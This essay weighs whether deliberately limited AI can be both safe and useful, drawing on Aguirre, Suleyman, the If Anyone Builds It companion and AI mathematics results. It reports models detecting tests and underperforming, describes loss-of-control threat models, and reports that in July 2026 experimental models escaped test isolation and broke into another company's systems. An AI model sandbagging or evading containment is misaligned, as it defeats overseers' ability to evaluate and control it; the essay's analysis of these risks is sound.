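# Whether AI of limited intelligence can be reliably safe and still useful

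## The argument, the reply and the terms

Limited AI is artificial intelligence that its makers deliberately restrict in the range of tasks it can do, how well it does them, how far it acts without a person's approval, or several of these. An everyday example is software that proposes shapes for an aircraft wing. People who study the risks of AI disagree about how much such restrictions improve safety. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at any cognitive work, because it might pursue aims its makers never intended and be impossible to stop. Some of them think limited AI is not a real solution, because it is too weak to be worth much and liable to grow strong anyway. Others reply that ordinary problem-solving programs already do valuable work without threatening anyone, and see no reason why that should end.

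A good deal of policy depends on who is right. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre calls for governments to cap the computing power that goes into AI, to stop companies from building smarter-than-human, autonomous, general-purpose systems. He proposes building powerful "Tool AI" instead, which he thinks could transform medicine and science under human control. His proposal is much less attractive if the limits fail or if limited systems turn out to be weak.

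### A machine for one theorem

Suppose engineers could build a machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven nineteenth-century conjecture that bears on how the prime numbers are spread. They might instruct it to print the proof and stay inside its "box", meaning the computer it runs on and the few channels they leave open. Or they might instruct it to do whatever humanity as a whole would want on reflection, a goal that some theorists have proposed for a very powerful AI. The box instruction looks far easier to write precisely. If it is, engineers can skip a large and difficult part of AI safety for machines of this kind, because proving a theorem or designing a lighter aeroplane doesn't require a formal theory of the good life.

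A machine that rewrites its own code still has to keep the clause about the box through every rewrite, which is equally hard whether the goal is grand or modest. The hypothesis also might have no proof from the standard axioms of mathematics, in which case a machine with no deadline would search forever, and more computing power would always help the search. A time limit fixes that flaw in the instruction, but it is less clear how many others there are. A theorem is also an easy case, because it consists of symbols and another program can check the proof line by line. Most of what people want from AI involves the physical world, where "stay in the box" is harder to define and success is harder to check.

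### The pessimistic argument in parts

Pessimists about limited AI usually answer with something that sounds like a single thought but contains four claims:

1. Great usefulness requires superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence is extremely dangerous.
3. Limited intelligence gives only limited usefulness.
4. In the long run, limited systems tend to become more capable.

The first two claims together imply that any greatly useful AI is dangerous, but they leave open whether weaker systems are safe. To conclude that limited AI is not reliably safe, a pessimist also needs the claim that limited systems become more capable, and the unstated assumption that they will improve enough to become dangerous before anyone stops the process. Someone could reject the claim about improvement and still think that limited AI is harmless but less useful than hoped. It is also possible to accept that claim but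 deny that usefulness requires superintelligence, and so expect a period of safe and valuable tools before the danger arrives.

The claim about limited usefulness is ambiguous. Read strictly, it only restates, as a contrapositive, the claim that great usefulness requires superintelligence. Read loosely, it means that usefulness rises with intelligence, so a limited system is less useful than an unlimited one. That is surely true, but it is compatible with limited systems curing diseases.

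The classic source for the idea that AI would tend to improve is a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Eliezer Yudkowsky quotes at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine "could design even better machines", which could design better ones still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". Because this argument starts from a machine that already surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, it gives no direct reason to think that a protein-folding program, which cannot design machines, would improve in the same way. Pessimists need another argument for systems that start out limited.

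*What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, a page in the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a good point about one popular kind of limit. According to the page, senior figures in AI have suggested that companies could keep making AI more powerful but use it only in ways that do not look dangerous. For example, a system with great rhetorical skill might persuade politicians worldwide to ban dangerous AI development just by talking, without robots or a biology laboratory. The page's objection is that harmless-looking actions can require dangerous capabilities. This seems right for the example, because a system able to talk every government into one policy could presumably talk them into others, and restricting its use would not reduce that ability.

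### The aeroplane reply

Opponents of the argument point to existing software. Programs that help engineers design aeroplanes are useful and not dangerous in the relevant sense, and theorem-proving programs safely settled open questions in mathematics well before modern AI. On this view, building a machine that solves hard problems is different from, and much easier than, building one that represents the wider world and tries to take control of it. Useful systems can have mundane goals. A self-driving car needs to reach its destination quickly with little risk of leaving the road or hitting somebody, and a medical system might look for ways to kill cancer cells with little damage to the rest of the body. Legislatures, courts and individuals can go on deciding what human welfare consists of.

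Pessimists do not deny any of this, and they agree that harmless, useful programs obviously exist. They reply that their argument was about AI capable of open-ended planning, which means working out its own intermediate steps towards a goal in situations its designers never listed. A wing optimiser only adjusts a fixed set of dimensions and computes the drag, so acquiring a second computer is not among the steps it can take.

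So the two sides were partly talking about different machines, and some of the disagreement disappears once each says which kind it means. They can still disagree about whether a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis would be more like the wing optimiser or the planner. Without a specific design to examine, people can only guess, and their guesses tend to follow their general outlook. The optimists also used to point out that engineers had made great progress on problem-solving programs and practically none on machines that plan in the open world, but the second half of that is no longer true. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a sharp rise during 2025 in the deployment of AI agents, systems that plan and act over several steps towards a goal.

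What survives can be put on a line. Let $u$ be the level of capability at which AI becomes greatly useful, and $d$ the level at which it could do catastrophic harm if its aims were wrong. Safe and useful limited AI requires

$$u < d$$

and it also requires that the system stay between the two. Pessimists deny the inequality, or doubt that anything stays put. A middle position grants that dangerous systems will be very useful as well, but expects many useful ones to come earlier, since plenty of valuable work needs no superhuman ability. People who deny the inequality take on an extra commitment. If capability rises smoothly and systems are already wildly dangerous by the time they become useful, there must have been earlier systems that were somewhat dangerous and not much use. That is not absurd (a computer worm fits the description), but it is a strong thing to believe about AI in general.

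The value of $u$ also depends on the task. It is evidently low for designing aeroplanes. Many pessimists have in mind the harder task of protecting the world from a dangerous superintelligence that somebody else builds. A well-behaved theorem prover doesn't help with that, so "not very useful" is a fair description of it for that purpose, though plainly not for the purposes of a hospital or an engineering firm.

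### Breadth, competence and autonomy

A single line simplifies "capability", which covers at least three properties that can vary separately. Breadth, or generality, is the range of tasks a system can do or quickly learn. Competence is how well it does a given task compared with skilled humans. Autonomy is how far it chooses and carries out actions without human approval. Aguirre divides capability in nearly the same way, but calls competence "intelligence", and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the combination of all three at or above the level of the most capable humans.

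AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's folded shape from its chemical sequence, is extremely competent and very narrow. It has almost no autonomy, because a biologist supplies the sequence and decides what to do with the answer. A robotic lawn mower is highly autonomous, since it works all afternoon without supervision, but it does a single undemanding job. A self-driving car is autonomous and highly competent at a task where mistakes can kill people, but it cannot do much besides drive. A chat assistant that only answers questions is broad and quite competent, with little autonomy.

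Aguirre holds that the grave danger lies in systems that combine all three properties, and that societies can govern the risks of other systems as they govern other powerful technologies. The examples fit his view fairly well, but some of the three limits are easier to remove than others. Making AlphaFold broad would require building a different system, whereas a developer can make the chat assistant autonomous just by connecting it to software that carries out its suggestions. There is a real difference between systems that answer and systems that act, but a developer can easily turn a system that answers into one that acts.

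### How systems drift

How engineers make these systems bears on whether a limit will hold. A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers, the weights, of which a large network has billions. To train it, engineers feed in examples, measure how far the output misses the target (the measure is the loss, $L$), and use calculus to find the small change in each weight that would reduce the miss. A program makes the change and repeats the process a great many times:

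$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $\nabla L(w)$ for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ for a small step size. A language model is a neural network that engineers train in this way to predict the next fragment of text, over an enormous body of writing. Companies then train it further, on sample answers or by reinforcing attempts that succeed, to make it a usable assistant. Nobody writes the resulting abilities in by hand and, as Aguirre stresses, nobody can read them off the weights. Unlike the makers of a traditional program, who can list what it does, the makers of a language model therefore have to test it to find out.

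The claim that limited systems tend to become more capable covers four processes. Drift within one system is the kind that talk of an intelligence explosion brings to mind, in which a running system might raise its own capability, for instance by rewriting its code or gaining access to more computers. Drift during training happens before anyone uses the product, when engineers train for one skill and get others they did not ask for. Drift in use happens when customers extend a system. For instance, a language model that used to answer questions can carry out tasks once someone gives it a web browser, a store of notes and a loop that feeds its output back in as the next input, even though its weights have not changed. Drift across successive products happens when a company's next system does more than its last, while each individual system stays as limited as it was on release.

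The risk that a limited system will make itself more capable and the risk that companies will sell less limited systems need different evidence and different remedies. Bengio and colleagues report that releases of AI agents accelerated in 2025 and that the agents' levels of autonomy rose. This is good evidence that newer products are less limited, and Aguirre offers a motive, which is that companies hope to make money by automating human work. But it is little evidence that a limited system would become more capable on its own. A developer can block self-modification by locking the system's weights and code, but only a law or an agreement could restrict what a competitor sells next year.

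"More capable" is also ambiguous because a system can become more competent without becoming broader. Chess engines have improved for decades and are now far better than the best human players, but they still only play chess. The pessimistic conclusion follows only if improvement means greater breadth, greater autonomy, or greater competence at something dangerous.

### Safe so far and reliably safe

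The aeroplane programs have a clean record, but a record is evidence only about the conditions that produced it. Even under those conditions, it is weaker evidence than people tend to assume. If a system completes $n$ independent uses without a disaster, the data rule out, at 95% confidence, only disaster rates above roughly $3/n$, so a thousand clean uses are compatible with a rate of about 1 in 330. That would be fine for misprinted invoices, but it is not reassuring for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Calling a system reliably safe means expecting it to stay safe under new tasks, careless or hostile users and the next upgrade, and we need a reason to expect that in addition to a clean record.

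The best available reason to think limited AI can be reliably safe is passive safety. A system is passively safe if it could not do catastrophic harm even with the wrong aims, because it lacks the ability. If the wing optimiser is given a badly mistaken objective, it produces a bad wing, which engineers will probably catch in testing. The safety of a powerful general model that refuses dangerous requests depends on the model continuing to refuse, or on somebody monitoring it. Its test results are also less reliable because, unlike a wing optimiser, some general models can detect when they are being tested and may then perform below their ability. Bengio and colleagues count this among the most pressing research problems.

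Passive safety addresses loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot correct or stop it. Bengio and colleagues treat this danger separately from misuse and malfunction, and the dispute over limited AI is mainly about it. Misuse requires only a person with bad intentions and a program that serves them. Bengio and colleagues list "nudification", the making of fake nude images of real people, among the abuses that have grown. A program that does only this is very narrow and will never seize control of anything, but it does harm every time it works as designed. Malfunction, or accident, involves neither a malicious user nor a system whose aims conflict with its user's, as when a self-driving car misreads a junction.

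Limits reduce some of these dangers more than others. Low autonomy makes loss of control less likely but does little against a determined criminal, who does the planning himself. Narrow breadth helps against misuse only if the domain is harmless. Limits are also harder to enforce on open-weight models, which anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards and connect the model to any tools they like, and limits that rely on the developer supervising its own servers no longer apply. Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the capability.

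## Whether great usefulness requires general intelligence

The claim that great usefulness requires superintelligence is hard to test as it stands, because people set very different standards for "great". The lowest standard is valuable work, which means that the AI contributes to good science or makes products people are glad to pay for. A much higher one is most of the benefits that people hope to get from AI, such as cures for most diseases and cheap clean energy. Pessimists often mean prevention, that is, stopping anyone else from building a dangerous system. Each standard has its own threshold, so the condition $u < d$ splits into

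$$u_{\text{work}} < d, \qquad u_{\text{benefits}} < d, \qquad u_{\text{prevention}} < d$$

and a pessimist who refutes one of these has not refuted the others.

Hardly anyone disputes that narrow AI can do valuable work, as wing optimisers and AlphaFold do. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human site, Aguirre points out that some of the most capable AI systems, such as those that recognise speech or make scientific predictions, are narrow and already outperform people at their particular tasks. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It* is mostly about using AI to prevent others from building superintelligence. Its best arguments are for the claim that any AI able to do this could also do a great many other things.

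### Why "just talking" is not a narrow task

The companion's main example is an AI that persuades politicians to ban dangerous AI development. If Anyone Builds It concludes that such a system must be able to think at least the thoughts that humans can think, even though it can look like a narrow system with one skill. The politicians would know its reputation for being able to convince anyone of anything, and once it had changed the first minister's mind, few others would agree to meet it. To persuade people who are on their guard, the AI would have to predict how each of them might react to many possible sentences, then choose a sequence that leads to an outcome they would normally resist.

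This doesn't hold as a general rule, because predicting people doesn't always require sharing their abilities. A pollster can forecast how a million people will vote without being able to do any of their jobs. But polls predict averages, and persuading one well-informed person about a hard subject is different. To guess which objection a finance minister will raise to a treaty on computer chips, and to have an answer ready, a system has to understand a lot about both finance and chips. To do the same for many ministers in many countries, it would have to understand many more subjects. So the companion seems right about this task. The same reasoning explains why chatbots had to be general and chess engines did not, since almost anything can come up in conversation.

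The companion also argues that developers could not confine the ability to predict and steer people to its intended use. Nobody designs the machinery behind that ability, so nobody can arrange for it to work only on the intended problem. An AI that has learned to drive red cars will also drive blue ones, and a safety plan that relied on its failing with blue cars would be foolish. Such transfer has limits, since learning to drive doesn't teach anyone to fly. But an AI that can plan around a wary politician's resistance is already doing something close to planning around its operators' resistance.

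Supporters of the idea also face a dilemma. If good arguments would convince politicians, people can present those arguments now. If only superhuman persuasion would convince them, the plan depends on a dangerous ability. In a middle case, AI helps campaigners write clearer briefs or translate them into forty languages. This is valuable but adds only modestly to prevention, since campaigners already have writers and translators.

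Other proposals for prevention have a similar problem. An AI might design radical new technologies that help governments stop dangerous AI from spreading, but people would have to build them from blueprints they did not fully understand and could not reliably check for safety.

### A machine that only writes proofs

Mathematics seems to avoid the blueprint problem, because a simple program can check a proof that no human understands. Suppose people choose a statement $S$ and write it in a formal language. The AI searches for a proof and outputs a string of symbols, $\pi$. A small trusted program, the checker, then goes through $\pi$ line by line. It tests whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule, and whether the last line is $S$. If everything passes, it reports $V(S,\pi) = 1$, and otherwise it reports 0. People see only that verdict. As long as the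 checker works correctly,

$$V(S,\pi) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; S \text{ follows from the axioms,}$$

and this is true whatever the aims of the system that wrote $\pi$. A hostile prover can't get a false proof accepted. It can hold back proofs that it has found, but over $n$ questions it gives people only $n$ yes-or-no answers, which leaves it far less room to influence anybody than a conversation would. Engineers would still need to worry about a very capable prover that found a way out of its computer, because the safety here comes from the narrow channel and not from any lack of ability. Even so, it is about as safe a way to use a powerful AI as anyone has suggested.

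It is hard to find a statement worth proving. The companion asks which theorem would prevent the next company's AI from acquiring a biology laboratory and ruining the future, and nobody has a good candidate. "I am safe to use" will not do, because a checker works only on mathematical statements. Somebody would first have to define mathematically what it means for a network with billions of weights to be safe. According to the companion, anyone who could write that definition would know so much about intelligence that they could probably skip the proof and design a safe AI directly. That inference is doubtful, because mathematicians can often state in a line what takes them centuries to prove. But nobody has a mathematical statement of safety, so the prover would have nothing to work on.

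The Riemann hypothesis has become a good test of this. In late 2026, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic said he believed he had proved it with the help of an unreleased version of Claude, the company's general language model, according to TechRadar's *An unreleased AI tackled a 150-year-old math problem*. He still has to produce an explanation that people can read, and mathematicians haven't widely accepted the result yet. If they do, the proof will settle one of the most famous problems in mathematics, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million, but it won't make it any harder for somebody to build a dangerous AI.

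Defenders of the proof-writing machine have replied to the companion in two ways. Some say that governments should set up a worldwide regime that bans all AI except provers attached to checkers. The companion grants that this could work, but says the prover would then be irrelevant because the regime itself would be preventing the danger. Others say that somebody is bound to think of an important theorem, but this reply leaves the hard part, thinking of the theorem, to somebody else.

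The companion calls this sort of reasoning a "shell game", after the street trick of moving a pea between cups. The AI's defenders describe a machine confined to formal proofs when asked whether it is dangerous, but when asked what good it would do, they assume that some unnamed proof would transform the world, as though the machine could do almost anything. This switch is easy to miss when a proposal is vague, and easier to catch when one system is described in detail and then judged on both its dangers and its benefits. Pessimists can make the opposite mistake by picturing an unrestricted planner when they discuss danger and a chess engine when they discuss usefulness.

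If we hold the prover fixed in this way, it does a little better than the companion allows. Aguirre wants researchers to prove that programs have particular properties, for example that a human can shut them down. Programmers can already do this for short programs and simple properties, and he hopes that AI which writes proofs will extend the method to much longer ones. He also wants governments to fund security features on computer chips that would let them track the computing behind powerful AI. Engineers could turn a claim such as "no software can switch off this chip's meter" into a mathematical statement about a circuit design, and a proof of it would help inspectors enforce a limit on computing. The proof would not stop anyone from tampering with the physical chip, and a government would still have to impose the limit. Seismometers similarly help enforce bans on nuclear tests by detecting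 explosions, but they cannot make a country sign a treaty. So narrow tools could help with prevention, though people would have to do most of it.

This is still where the pessimists' premise is strongest, since nobody has described a narrow system that would stop other developers by itself. The companion acknowledges that its general conclusion rests on a failed search for a plan that is both narrow and effective, though it suggests that the failure is probably no accident. To establish more, pessimists would have to show that governments equipped with narrow tools could not stop other developers either. Aguirre's plan depends on governments being able to do so, since it relies on legal caps on computing rather than on AI. He and the companion therefore agree that prevention would require an enforced regime, and they differ mainly over how much people could gain from AI while it lasted.

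### Chess engines and chatbots

The companion has one argument that bears on the benefits. When Deep Blue, a chess computer built by IBM, beat the world champion in 1997, it had little effect on the economy. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, made people expect large economic changes. The companion attributes the difference to ChatGPT's broader abilities, and infers that AIs able to reshape the world on their own will probably be more general still.

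There is something to this. The value of a system is very roughly a sum over the tasks that it improves,

$$W = \sum_i v_i \, g_i,$$

where $v_i$ is how much task $i$ matters to people and $g_i$ is how much better the system makes it go. Deep Blue contributes a single term and ChatGPT contributes thousands. But Deep Blue's single term was also tiny, because better chess is not worth much to anyone outside chess. The comparison can't tell us whether narrowness or the choice of chess explains the small effect. Predicting protein shapes is also a single task, and it matters a great deal more.

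A large collection of narrow systems could also cover many terms of the sum. Most earlier technology developed this way, with one machine for flying and another for washing clothes. But each system costs money to build, and some jobs may be hard to divide. A general manager deals with law, money and people's feelings in the same meeting, and three separate programs might not do that job well. The phrase "on their own" also matters, because a measure of usefulness should include what people achieve with a tool. AlphaFold helps patients only when biologists and drug companies act on its predictions, which they do.

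### Almost everything, more slowly

Aguirre relies on this kind of cooperation when he claims that tools can give humanity "(almost) everything" it wants from AI. Better nuclear physics, he says, requires better tools for the nuclear physicists the world already has, not an AI nuclear physicist. He thinks medicine, too, needs strong tools for its existing biologists and chemists more than it needs a server farm of artificial geniuses.

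Aguirre's broad definition of a tool covers systems that only answer questions, narrow systems that are better than any human, and general systems that are about as capable as humans. He rules out only AGI and superintelligence, and wants great care with anything close to them. He would also let engineers combine AI systems and ordinary programs into a general and highly capable whole, as long as no single part comes near AGI and people can follow what the parts do. He denies that people need a single machine that is broad, brilliant and independent all at once. He does not claim that narrow systems would be enough, so he can accept everything the companion says about ChatGPT.

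The approach has a price, which he calls "a real cost": cures for all diseases will take longer. A formula from computing, known as Amdahl's law, gives an idea of how much longer. Suppose people must do a fraction $h$ of a research project themselves, and tools make the rest go $s$ times faster. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s} \;\le\; \frac{1}{h}.$$

If people do a fifth of the work, even infinitely fast tools cannot make the project more than five times faster. An autonomous AGI could remove that limit by taking over the human share, but it couldn't speed up steps that are slow for other reasons. A drug trial that follows patients for three years takes three years whoever designed the drug. The more of medicine that consists of such steps, the less people lose by using tools instead of an AGI.

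Aguirre adds that waiting is better than rushing even if AGI does offer something enormous that tools cannot. If people wait until they can build it safely, he argues, almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits, whereas a mistake could end everything. That is too generous to waiting, because people who die in the meantime get nothing. About 60 million people die each year, out of roughly 8 billion alive. Suppose that AGI would prevent all of those deaths immediately and that tools would prevent none, which is the assumption least favourable to Aguirre. A ten-year delay then costs 600 million lives, while extinction would cost 8 billion. Waiting saves more of the people now alive if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than

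$$\frac{0.6 \text{ billion}}{8 \text{ billion}} = 7.5\%.$$

Anyone who also counts future generations will accept a much smaller reduction in risk as a reason to wait. Someone who puts the total risk at 1% and counts only people alive today should prefer to rush, unless tools could prevent most of the deaths that would otherwise occur during the wait. The disagreement about waiting is therefore mostly about how dangerous AGI would be, and the usefulness of tools matters less than one might expect.

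To support his claim about benefits, Aguirre would have to show that human experts would not slow research down too much, and that systems assembled from safe parts would stay under control. The Keep The Future Human chapter calls tools only "probably" manageable, and only while they remain comparable to the most advanced systems of the time, March 2025. Companies have since built much stronger ones. In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models got around the restrictions meant to isolate them during a test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Those models acted with considerable autonomy, so they are not examples of tools going wrong, but they do show that the most advanced systems of 2025 are no longer a safe guide to what "comparable to today" allows.

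### Superintelligence one domain at a time

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, makes a bolder version of the claim in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025). He proposes systems that far exceed human experts but "tend towards the domain specific", with real restrictions on their autonomy. He expects them to deliver almost all the benefits of AI while avoiding the most extreme risks, because superintelligences for separate domains should be easier to contain than one that does everything. He doesn't claim they would meet the standard of prevention. He says that less safe kinds of superintelligence may develop faster and operate more freely, and that only coordination among companies and governments can solve this problem.

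Suleyman gives three applications: medicine, clean energy, and a personal AI companion for everyone who wants one. The companion is meant to help people learn, get things done and feel supported, and to adapt to the details of their lives. This task is about as broad as a task can be, for the same reason that persuading politicians is broad. Its designers might still limit its autonomy, but they could hardly confine it to one subject.

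Suleyman's main example is medicine, and his evidence is the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO. It uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors, asking about the patient, ordering tests and debating possible diagnoses. Suleyman reported that it solved 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, compared with about 20% for the best human doctors. A peer-reviewed study in *Science* followed in October 2026. According to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 such cases, compared with 36.1% for doctors, and 80.3% of 325 emergency cases, compared with 46.8% for doctors.

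The comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it is. The doctors were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle cases this hard. The system also got its information from another AI agent that looked up details in existing records, so it never had to take a history from a confused or frightened patient. The comparison is still good evidence that AI can be very useful in medicine.

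It is much weaker evidence that the AI can be narrow. MAI-DxO is a set of instructions and roles wrapped around a general language model. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, gives results for three such models with and without the wrapper:

| Underlying general model | Difficult cases, model alone | Difficult cases, with MAI-DxO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 78.9% | about 83% |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 72% | almost 87% |
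| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 46.4% | almost 69% |

The wrapper helps, especially with the weaker model, but Gemini with the wrapper still does worse than either OpenAI model without it. On the emergency cases, GPT-5.5 scored about 85% with or without the wrapper. Most of the medical skill therefore comes from models that can also write software and discuss treaties. Using such a model only for diagnosis restricts what people ask it to do but leaves its other abilities intact. Someone who calls MAI-DxO safe because it is domain-specific, and useful because of these scores, is making the switch that the companion criticizes.

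Microsoft's work since the proposal has also become more general. In early 2026, Suleyman predicted that AI would fully automate most of the tasks of lawyers, accountants and project managers within 12 to 18 months (Outlook Business, *Microsoft May Launch Its Own AI Model This Year*). In June he presented seven new models for reasoning, coding and other tasks, which he described as building blocks for superintelligence (Jungco, 2026, *Microsoft AI CEO*). *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) describes a superintelligence team that first builds its own general frontier models and then tunes them for specific industries. By November, Suleyman had published test results for a new Microsoft base model that were close to those of an OpenAI model, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (*微软 AI 负责人苏莱曼：支持 OpenAI 提高透明度的倡议*). He also wrote that everyone in the industry was working towards safe and beneficial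 AGI, although a year earlier he had rejected talk of a race to AGI.

The company has kept more of the proposal's limits on autonomy, at least in its stated policy. In September it published a draft code of conduct that requires its models to stay within their authorised scope and accept attempts to correct them or shut them down. Microsoft also rejects a race towards general-purpose superintelligence and accepts that it may have to give up some generality, autonomy or capability, as InfoCom reports in *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026). Microsoft has not yet trained any model on the code. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) says a revised version should guide development from 2027.

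A better test of Suleyman's idea may come from a model that Microsoft is building with the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, for release in 2027. The Mayo Clinic calls it purpose-built for healthcare and contrasts it with general-purpose models. But healthcare is itself a wide domain. Rogerson (2026), in *Microsoft and Mayo Clinic develop AI healthcare model*, says that the model should support "the broadest scope of clinical reasoning", which draws on chemistry, statistics, and judgement about what patients leave out. To support Suleyman's idea, Microsoft would have to show that the model diagnoses as well as the best general systems and is also poor at dangerous tasks outside medicine, such as breaking into computers. If the company starts from a general model and adds medical training, a high diagnostic score will show only that the model is useful, not that it is poor at those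 dangerous tasks.

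## Specialised and general systems on the same problems

The most direct way to find out whether a job needs a general system is to give it to a specialised one. Mathematics offers many such attempts, and it suits this dispute because people originally argued about a machine for proving the Riemann hypothesis. In 2024 specialised programs produced the most striking results. By late 2026 general language models had far surpassed them, and one had helped to prove the hypothesis. Geometry is an exception, and there are probably several more outside mathematics.

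### Silver at the Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest in which school students try six hard problems over two sessions of four and a half hours each. In July 2024 two specialised programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six, the first time AI had reached the silver-medal standard. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) reports a joint score of 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants earned.

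AlphaProof writes its proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Lean serves as the checker $V(S,\pi)$ that a proof-writing machine needs. People had written too few proofs in this form to train a neural network well, so the engineers adapted Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. According to Nature Asia (2025), the training data came to 80 million formal statements.

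A second network then tried to prove or disprove each statement by searching through possible next steps. Its training used AlphaZero, an algorithm that had earlier taught itself chess, shogi and Go. Whenever Lean accepted a proof, training made the steps in that proof more likely in future. In simplified form, the engineers were looking for weights $w$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi \sim p_w(\cdot \mid S)}\big[V(S,\pi)\big],$$

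which is the chance that a proof drawn from the network passes the check. AlphaProof went on training during the contest. It generated variations of each problem and learned from the ones it managed to prove, until it found a full solution.

This worked for two algebra problems and one in number theory, including a problem that only five students solved, but it failed on both combinatorics problems. The programs also had easier conditions than the students. People translated the problems into formal language by hand, and the programs took up to three days on some problems, though they finished one within minutes.

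AlphaGeometry 2 solved the remaining problem, which was in geometry. Its symbolic engine uses fixed rules to deduce whatever follows from a diagram. If the engine gets stuck, a language model adds a point or line, and the engine runs again on the larger diagram. In 2024 the model added a point that created several pairs of similar triangles, and the program finished within 19 seconds of receiving the formal statement.

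### Geometry without a language model

Olympiad geometry turns out to need even less than this. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, went back to a classic technique that turns a diagram into polynomial equations and solves them by algebra. A later program called HAGeo, which *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) describes, chooses extra points by simple rules of thumb. Researchers tried all of these programs on the same 30 Olympiad problems:

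| Program | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Symbolic program built on Wu's method | 21 |
| First AlphaGeometry, with a language model | 25 |
| Symbolic engine with extra points chosen at random | 25 |
| First AlphaGeometry combined with Wu's method | 27 |
| HAGeo | 28 |

The first AlphaGeometry's language model learned from 100 million artificial examples, but choosing points at random did just as well. HAGeo also solved the geometry problems from the 2024 and 2025 Olympiads within 20 seconds each. This is good evidence for the optimists. HAGeo performs at gold-medal level in its field and can only add points to diagrams and draw conclusions, so it is passively safe in the same way as the wing optimiser.

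AlphaGeometry2's field is small, though, and people have to do a lot of work to enlarge such a field. Chervonyi, Le and Luong (2025), in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, report that the program solved 84% of the Olympiad geometry problems from 2000 to 2024. Its input language can express only 88% of them, so three quarters of the problems it failed to solve were ones the language could not express. Coverage was only 66% until engineers extended the language, for instance to problems about moving points.

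AlphaProof is a less clear example of specialised AI, because its training problems came from Gemini, a general model. AlphaGeometry 2's language model shared only its design with Gemini, and engineers trained it from scratch on artificial geometry problems. Both programs did narrow work at the contest, but AlphaProof could not have reached that level in the same way without Gemini.

### From competition problems to research

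In 2024 Google DeepMind was also experimenting with a version of Gemini that reasoned in ordinary language, so people did not have to translate problems by hand. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind have since reached Olympiad gold-medal level, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. But Olympiad problems have known answers and can be solved with methods that a gifted teenager can learn. Open research problems are a much harder test, and Nature Asia reports that AlphaProof's developers acknowledged its limits on other kinds of difficult problem.

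Attempts at open problems began badly. In autumn 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5, the company's general model, had solved ten open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that GPT-5 had instead found existing papers that the keeper of the list didn't know about. Soon afterwards the company Harmonic said that its mathematical model, Aristotle, had settled Erdős problem 124 in six hours. A proof checker confirmed the result, but the problem exists in two versions and Aristotle had proved the easier one. Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who explained that Erdős had left out an important assumption in two of his three papers on the problem, so the version stated there followed from a known theorem. The checker worked correctly,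 but people still have to make sure that the statement it checks is the one they care about.

The general models then improved quickly. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. The company had used an internal version of Astra, its next major general model, and claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each result. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent similar amounts on without solving.

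Specialised provers also made progress on open questions, though apparently on a smaller scale. Engineer News (2026) reports that AlphaProof Nexus, a successor to AlphaProof, solved nine open Erdős problems and proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences. Even if those figures are right, none of these results is as prominent as what OpenAI and Anthropic announced that autumn.

### The 722 manuscripts

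On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and Boursorama's *Un modèle mystérieux d'OpenAI réalise des avancées en mathématiques* calculates that fewer than one in ten led to a published family. AlphaProof Nexus had a similar rate on the number sequences, 9%, but the figures can't be compared because the problems differed so much in difficulty. The Olympiad was a fairer test in one respect, because its organisers chose the problems and everyone could see the failures.

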